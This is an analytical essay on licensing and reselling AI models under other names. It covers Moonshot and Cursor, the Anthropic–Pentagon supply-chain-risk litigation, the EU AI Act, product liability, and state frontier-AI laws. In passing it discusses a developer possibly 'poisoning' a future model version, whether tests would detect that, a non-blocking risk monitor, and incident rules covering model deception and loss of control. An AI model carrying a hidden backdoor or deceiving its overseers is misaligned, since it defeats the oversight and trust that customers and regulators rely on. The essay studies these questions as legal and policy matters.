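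The rule solves part of the labelling problem, because customers can see the base model in the product's name. But they can't learn from the name how the model was later changed or tested. Meta may also be blamed for other companies' work, because a model that a small firm retrains badly still carries Meta's brand. A drug company does not face this risk with an authorised generic, since the distributor leaves off the brand name and cannot alter the tablets. Under trademark law, an owner that lets others use its brand without checking the quality of their products can also lose its rights in the brand.

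Henderson and Lemley include naming rules among the terms that courts could find pre-empted, because such rules concern copying and altering the model. Trademark law may not help a developer that wants credit either. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company copied an old television series whose copyright had expired, edited it, and sold it under its own name. The Supreme Court held that trademark law did not require the company to credit the original makers, because the law concerned the producer of the tapes on sale. A company that sold retrained weights under its own name could use the same defence.

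### Why a private licence is stronger

Most of these weaknesses apply to published weights. A developer that transfers weights privately can negotiate a signed contract with one known company, and courts may be more willing to enforce such a contract than terms posted on a website. The contract can set the payment due for each breach, so the parties don't have to argue about how much the developer lost. It can also require the licensee to get the same promises from anyone who receives a copy.

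Trade-secret law also protects a developer's weights if they are valuable because others do not know them and the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Moonshot gave up this protection for Kimi K2.5 when it published the weights. OpenAI's weights presumably remain protected even though Microsoft holds a copy, because Microsoft must keep them confidential. Encryption of the kind Google uses would help a developer prove that it had taken reasonable steps.

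Unlike a contract, trade-secret law can bind someone who never dealt with the developer. Suppose an employee of a licensee steals a copy of the weights and sells it to another company. The developer can sue the buyer if the buyer knew, or should have known, that the weights were stolen. But if the employee posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the secret is probably lost, and suing the employee will not recover their value. Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering. A competitor could argue that training a model on another model's answers counts as this, though Henderson and Lemley think the point is unclear.

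The law against breaking digital locks protects copyrighted works, so if weights are not copyrightable, it may not cover encrypted weights on their own. A developer could argue that breaking the lock also gave access to the software stored with the weights, which is probably copyrightable.

Moonshot also has little practical leverage over Cursor. It could keep its next model's weights private or refuse to let Fireworks offer them to Cursor, but Cursor could go on using Kimi K2.5. Cursor may not need the next model. It became part of SpaceX in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the two companies have been training a much larger model from scratch.

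## A customer that refused the developer's limits on use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Moonshot had little control over Cursor once Cursor had Kimi's weights. Anthropic also had little technical control over the US military, but its terms forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence contracts. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received that label before.

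### How the military ran Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described the arrangement in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. After Anthropic delivered each model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it had no access to the model and could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

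Anthropic also could not update a model already in service. To change anything, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested on prompts that imitated real tasks. The Pentagon then decided whether to use the replacement.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

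Anthropic influenced the military's use of Claude only by training the models and by setting a usage policy that its partners accepted by contract. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the bans and could not see directly whether anyone broke them.

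The bans did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new installation of Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

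Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasons for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

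Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

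Michael had set out the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

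Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but to a military commander it would sound like having to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle.

### Two laws and two results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin, in California, considered a law on military procurement that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The federal appeals court in Washington considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition.

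Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss a poisoned model. She held that the law concerned covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

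Judge Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

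Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and he wrote that this definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch, but Katsas answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The Pentagon could reject an update it distrusted, but if it rejected them all it would soon be using an outdated model, and Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

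Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and the Pentagon still gave it work. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic turned down a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law uses "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read the word as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

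The majority was right that a customer who cannot see inside a model depends on whoever trains the next one, but this is true of every developer, including those that accept all lawful uses. Anthropic differed from them mainly by announcing what it would not allow, and a saboteur would be unlikely to do that. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements describe different threats.

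On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Lin's ruling removed only the designation before her, so the one under the 2018 law remains in force.

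### Why a state may refuse a supplier's limits

Suppose a hundred armed drones attack a warship. The crew cannot assess each one in time, so the captain wants an AI model to choose the targets and fire. Government lawyers consider this legal, but the model's licence bans lethal autonomous warfare. The navy needs to know months before any attack whether it can use the model this way, because it has to design the ship's defences and train the crew accordingly. It also cannot accept a supplier that might change its mind later.

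The ban on mass surveillance could cause a different problem, because its boundary is unclear. An intelligence agency might search a large set of foreign messages that includes some from Americans. The agency and the developer could disagree about whether this is mass surveillance, perhaps during an urgent investigation.

Another argument, based on democracy, is that voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but voters have no such power over a software company's directors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

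### Why a developer may decline

A developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails. If Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude sometimes mistakes a civilian aircraft for a military one, Anthropic has good reason not to sell Claude for choosing targets, even if the law would allow it. At a hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic banned autonomous weapons for much the same reason.

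"Lawful" is also a weak limit when the law is out of date. A government may legally hold many separate records about its citizens, and the amount of work needed to read them all has long protected people's privacy. A model that can read and connect millions of records removes that protection without any change in the law. A developer may reasonably not want to take part until legislators have considered this.

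A government can still buy AI elsewhere when one developer refuses to sell to it. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, which had offered to help it move to another supplier.

The designation went much further. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what dealing with the company might mean for them. One partner switched to a competing model for a non-defence contract with the FDA.

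A state and a developer that disagree on terms can in principle part ways, but this is harder when few models are good enough. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. A state that badly needs one company's model has a strong reason to use its legal powers rather than walk away.

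### Control as a cost to the licensee

The control that a developer keeps under a licence protects the developer but is a disadvantage to the licensee, which may ask for a lower price or refuse to sign. Anthropic kept only two contractual bans, which it could not enforce, and the ability to train the next version. Google keeps far more control over a connected Gemini server, which it can shut down remotely. A customer that rejected Anthropic's terms would be unlikely to accept the risk of a remote shutdown.

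Better drafting could make limits on use easier for customers to accept. The licence could define each banned use with examples and fix the list for the whole term. It could let the licensee continue a disputed use while an arbitrator decides whether the licence allows it, and require the developer to document every change in a new version's behaviour. These terms would probably reassure a hospital or bank, but they would not reassure the Pentagon, because it objected to a supplier setting any limit beyond the law.

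Few licensees have the Pentagon's power to get a developer banned from an entire industry, but a bank that dislikes a developer's terms can still buy from a competitor with looser ones. The developer then loses the sale, and the use it wanted to prevent goes ahead anyway. A developer's limits are therefore effective only if the other capable developers adopt similar ones or a legislature imposes them on everyone.

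Drug distributors have little reason to make a similar complaint. The approval holder does not oversee how doctors and patients use most drugs, so a distributor such as Prasco gives up almost no freedom by selling under Pfizer's approval. Hikma faces limits on how it sells Xyrem, but they come from the FDA, and it could not avoid them by switching suppliers. Similar public rules for AI would answer the objection that a private company was overriding an elected government. They would be hardest to get for military and surveillance uses, because the government would have to support limits on itself.

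## Legal duties when a model is sold under another name

The European Union and California already regulate the companies behind powerful AI models, and New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. However, neither the EU nor the United States requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its release. Prasco could sell Pfizer's contraceptive injection because FDA had approved that product and held Pfizer to the duties that came with the approval. A company that sells another developer's model has no such approval to sell under. Instead, European law often places legal duties on the seller, while the state laws place them on the developer.

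### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the part that produces its answers. The Act calls the company responsible for either one its "provider", so a single product can have two providers.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that supplies its model to another company in the EU is the model's provider, and the company that builds a product from it may be the system's provider. Copying the weights onto a customer's own machines counts as putting the model on the market, just as offering it over a network does. A developer therefore can't avoid a provider's duties by transferring its weights.

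A company that commissions a model from another company and sells it is the model's provider. Apple says its models were custom-built in collaboration with Google, so Apple may be their provider even if Google did much of the work.

A developer outside Europe can also exclude the EU in its licence. If an American licensee ignores a clear exclusion and sells a product containing the model there, the licensee becomes the model's provider.

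According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model's provider must tell companies that build on the model what tasks it is meant for, which uses are acceptable, how to integrate it and where its training data came from. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and keep fuller records for the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

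Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval before selling the model.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

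Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to document the model for others, unless it has systemic risk. A company that builds on published weights may therefore have to discover the model's limitations for itself.

### When retraining makes a company the provider

A company that alters someone else's model can become the provider of the altered version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens when the change takes more than a third as much computing power as training the original did. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

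Suppose the original training took 100 units of computing power. A company would exceed the threshold by adding 34 units, but not 33. It therefore becomes a provider once its own share is more than a quarter of the combined total.

Cursor did three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2, which is about three times as much as Moonshot did and nine times the threshold. If Cursor did 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, that is about 5.7 times as much as Moonshot did and 17 times the threshold. Cursor is therefore probably the provider of both models in the EU, if it sells them there. It could argue that a coding model is too narrow to count as general-purpose, but the Commission treats code as text, and a model built on Kimi can probably still do many other things.

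As a modifier, Cursor would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, while Moonshot would remain responsible for the base model. If Kimi had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the altered model had it too, and Cursor would have to notify the Commission and meet the stricter rules on testing and incidents.

A licensee may not know how much computing power was used to train the original model. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the true threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, but the substitute would be about 90 times lower. A licensee that plans to retrain a model should therefore ask for the licence to state the figure.

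The Commission chose computing power as the test partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test. The test would miss small, harmful changes, but companies can at least use it to tell in advance whether a modification would make them providers.

### Putting a new name on a high-risk system

The AI Act's own-brand rule applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

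In all these cases, the original provider stops being the provider of that system. This is almost the reverse of what happens with an authorised generic. If Pfizer's injection had been a high-risk AI system in Europe, Prasco would have taken over Pfizer's duties by putting its own name on it.

The rule about names may have an exception, because it applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". On a broad reading, a developer and a reseller could agree that the developer stays responsible, which would come very close to an authorised generic. A narrower reading would only let them decide who does the work and who pays for it, and a regulator could still pursue the reseller. The narrow reading seems safer for a reseller to plan on, because the next paragraph of Article 25 ends the original provider's status as provider without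 mentioning contracts.

A reseller may know little about how the system works, so the original provider must help it. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But a provider does not owe this help if it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could say this in its standard terms, and a careless reseller would then have all the duties without any right to the help.

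Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies the model inside it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish template terms for these contracts. A deadline for correcting faults would be a sensible term to include, because a reseller that can test a model cannot repair it without the weights and the skill to retrain them.

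These rules do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Companies also lack some guidance. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted in June that the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on responsibilities between companies and on what counts as a substantial modification.

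### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets out what companies must do. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, determines whom an injured person can sue. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product. According to its recitals, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer.

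A company also counts as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on the product. An injured person can claim against both that company and the actual maker, and each can be liable for the whole amount. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's maker is liable alongside the company that built the product, so the developer of a model inside someone else's chatbot could have to pay.

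The companies can agree between themselves who bears the cost, but no contract can limit what the injured person may claim. Under one provision, a large company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that firm. A start-up that licenses its model to a bank could ask for this protection, although the bank's customers could still sue the start-up.

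A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or a missing safety update while the manufacturer still controlled the product, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that can update a licensee's copy may therefore be exposed to liability for longer than one that transfers the weights and ends its involvement, which unfortunately discourages continued support.

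The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so if a biased model wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on other laws.

### Duties that stay with developers in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier models. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

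According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages the risks of its frontier models. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally. California's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that do not comply.

The developer keeps these duties when a licensee runs the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that "deploying" a model includes making it available to a third party to use, modify or copy. A developer that gives a licensee the weights of a new model is therefore deploying it, even if the public never sees the developer's name.

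New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law, following amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only licenses, hosts or deploys other companies' models is not a frontier developer under the amended Act. A licensee could still become one if it trained a model extensively enough.

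Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, the same as the FDA allows an approval holder to report a serious, unexpected side effect. But the definition of an incident is narrow. The text published by the New York State Senate covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, certain kinds of deception by a model, and unauthorised access or changes to the weights that lead to death or injury.

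The last of these could apply if a licensee altered the weights without permission and somebody died as a result. The developer would have to report the incident but might never find out about it, because neither law requires the licensee to tell the developer, whereas a drug distributor must pass on a side-effect report within five days. California lets any member of the public report an incident, so a licensee could do so voluntarily. But the state can keep these reports out of public records, so one licensee might not learn about a fault that another had reported.

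Federal policy has mostly opposed such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress could remove the developers' duties in both states.

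Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was written to compensate injured customers. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defects. A company that deployed another developer's system could be liable as a developer if it had substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. This is closer to American drug law than to the EU's directive, because liability would depend more on what the seller had done than on whose name was on the product.

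### Which company is better placed

| Law | When another company sells under its own name | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **US drug law (authorised generics)** | Main duties stay with the approval holder | Now |
| **AI Act, general-purpose models** | Duties usually stay with the developer, but a company that retrains the model heavily gains its own | Since August 2025 |
| **AI Act, high-risk systems** | Duties move to the seller, and the original provider usually has to help | December 2027 or August 2028 |
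| **Product Liability Directive** | The seller becomes liable, and the developer can be liable too | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| **SB 53 and the RAISE Act** | Duties stay with the developer | January 2026 and January 2027 |

Giving duties to the seller makes sense when the seller has shaped the product, which a drug distributor doesn't do. The European rule works less well when the seller has changed only the name. The seller would then have to assess a system it did not build, while the developer would no longer be the provider. The developer would still have duties for the underlying model, but those are more general and would not include, for example, checking whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly.

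Drug distributors report to the approval holder, but Article 25 mainly requires the original provider to pass information to the new one. If ten resellers each noticed one strange failure, Article 25 would not require any of them to tell the developer, the only company that could see that all ten failures had the same cause. The parties should add a duty to report such failures to their contract.

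### A hospital chatbot that gives bad advice

Suppose an American developer licenses its model to a German software company. The company builds a chatbot, puts its own name on it and sells it to a hospital in 2029, advertising that it can advise patients after surgery. A patient tells the chatbot that one of his calves is swollen and painful, and it advises him to rest and massage the leg. He has a blood clot, which travels to his lungs, and he spends a month in intensive care.

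Under the AI Act, the software company is the system's provider because it built the chatbot and sold it under its own name. A chatbot meant to give medical advice would probably count as a medical device. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that medical devices remain under the Act's full high-risk rules. The company would have had to show that the chatbot met those rules before selling it. The developer would still be the model's provider. If the model had systemic risk, the developer might also have to report the injury, but only if somebody told it what had happened.

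The company could not avoid this by describing the product vaguely. According to Mayer Brown, under the Commission's draft guidance, if a company presents a system as broadly useful and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too.

If the patient's losses were €300,000, he could claim the whole sum from the software company under the Product Liability Directive. He could also claim it from the developer if a defect in the model had made the chatbot defective, though he could collect it only once. If the hospital had put its own name on the chatbot, he might also be able to sue the hospital as a manufacturer. But a woman who received Prasco's injection in the United States could in practice pursue only Pfizer.

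The cause of the bad advice would matter more to the two companies than to the patient, who would have a claim against the software company either way. If the model overlooked signs of a blood clot regardless of its instructions, the software company could pay the patient and try to recover the money from the developer. If the software company had instructed the chatbot to avoid sending patients back to hospital, the developer could argue that the defect came from the chatbot's design.

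The patient would probably struggle to prove how the model had failed, but the directive helps him. Once his claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

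The software company might reply that it supplied information, which the new directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that a mistaken health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The patient could argue that a newspaper prints what someone wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produced the dangerous answer as it ran. His argument seems stronger, because the new directive names AI systems as products and gives media files and e-books as examples of excluded information. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

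If the same thing happened in California, SB 53 would do little to help him. An ordinary medical mistake that injured one patient would not be a critical safety incident, and the act does not provide compensation. He would have to sue under state injury law, as the women in the Depo-Provera cases did.

### Approval before release

A legislature could create the missing approval by requiring a regulator to examine a frontier model before its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a similar scheme to a Senate committee in May 2023, in which an agency would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences.

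Requiring regulatory approval for models would make licensing much clearer. The regulator would examine a particular version of the weights, and any licensee could sell that version under the developer's approval. A company that retrained the weights would need its own approval, perhaps through a shorter application that relied on the original tests. The regulator could also stop every licensee's sales at once by withdrawing the approval, as the FDA can.

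It would also change who has to produce the evidence. Drug companies run expensive trials mainly because they cannot sell a drug without them. AI developers already test their models, but a developer that chooses its own tests and judges the results has a conflict of interest, especially when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product that a regulator would approve is hard to define, and many different companies help make and run it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and a harm may spread beyond the model's users. Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval later, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation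 could make it more practical.

A regulator could approve a model's weights and still know little about a hospital chatbot built on them, because prompts and tools also shape what the model does. It could approve each finished product instead, but there may be thousands of products built on one model.

Timing is another problem, because a drug can do little harm to the public before it goes on sale, whereas a thief could steal a model's weights before release, or a developer could misuse the model internally without ever selling it. To deal with the most serious risks, approval would therefore have to cover training and internal use, which would be much more intrusive than FDA's review of a new drug.

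A regulator would need technical standards before it could fairly refuse to approve a model, and these can take years to write. The European Commission asked for similar standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, but only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Established developers might also use the approval process against newer ones, as buyers accused Jazz of doing with Xyrem's safety programme.

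At least one proposal made since Carpenter and Ezell wrote is more limited. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Developers would have to submit to the tests and hand over information on request, but they would not have to pass the tests to deploy the model.

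This seems a reasonable first step, because the results would help show which tests predict real harm. Approval could then begin with a few severe dangers that a regulator can test for, such as help with biological weapons. Medical chatbots and other specialised products could go through separate reviews for their particular uses, as medical devices do.

Any such law should also say whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits. A developer with an approved model could try the pre-emption defence that Pfizer raised, arguing that the regulator had fixed the model's safeguards and the developer could not change them. Unless the law ruled out this defence, approval could make it harder for people harmed by a model to win compensation.
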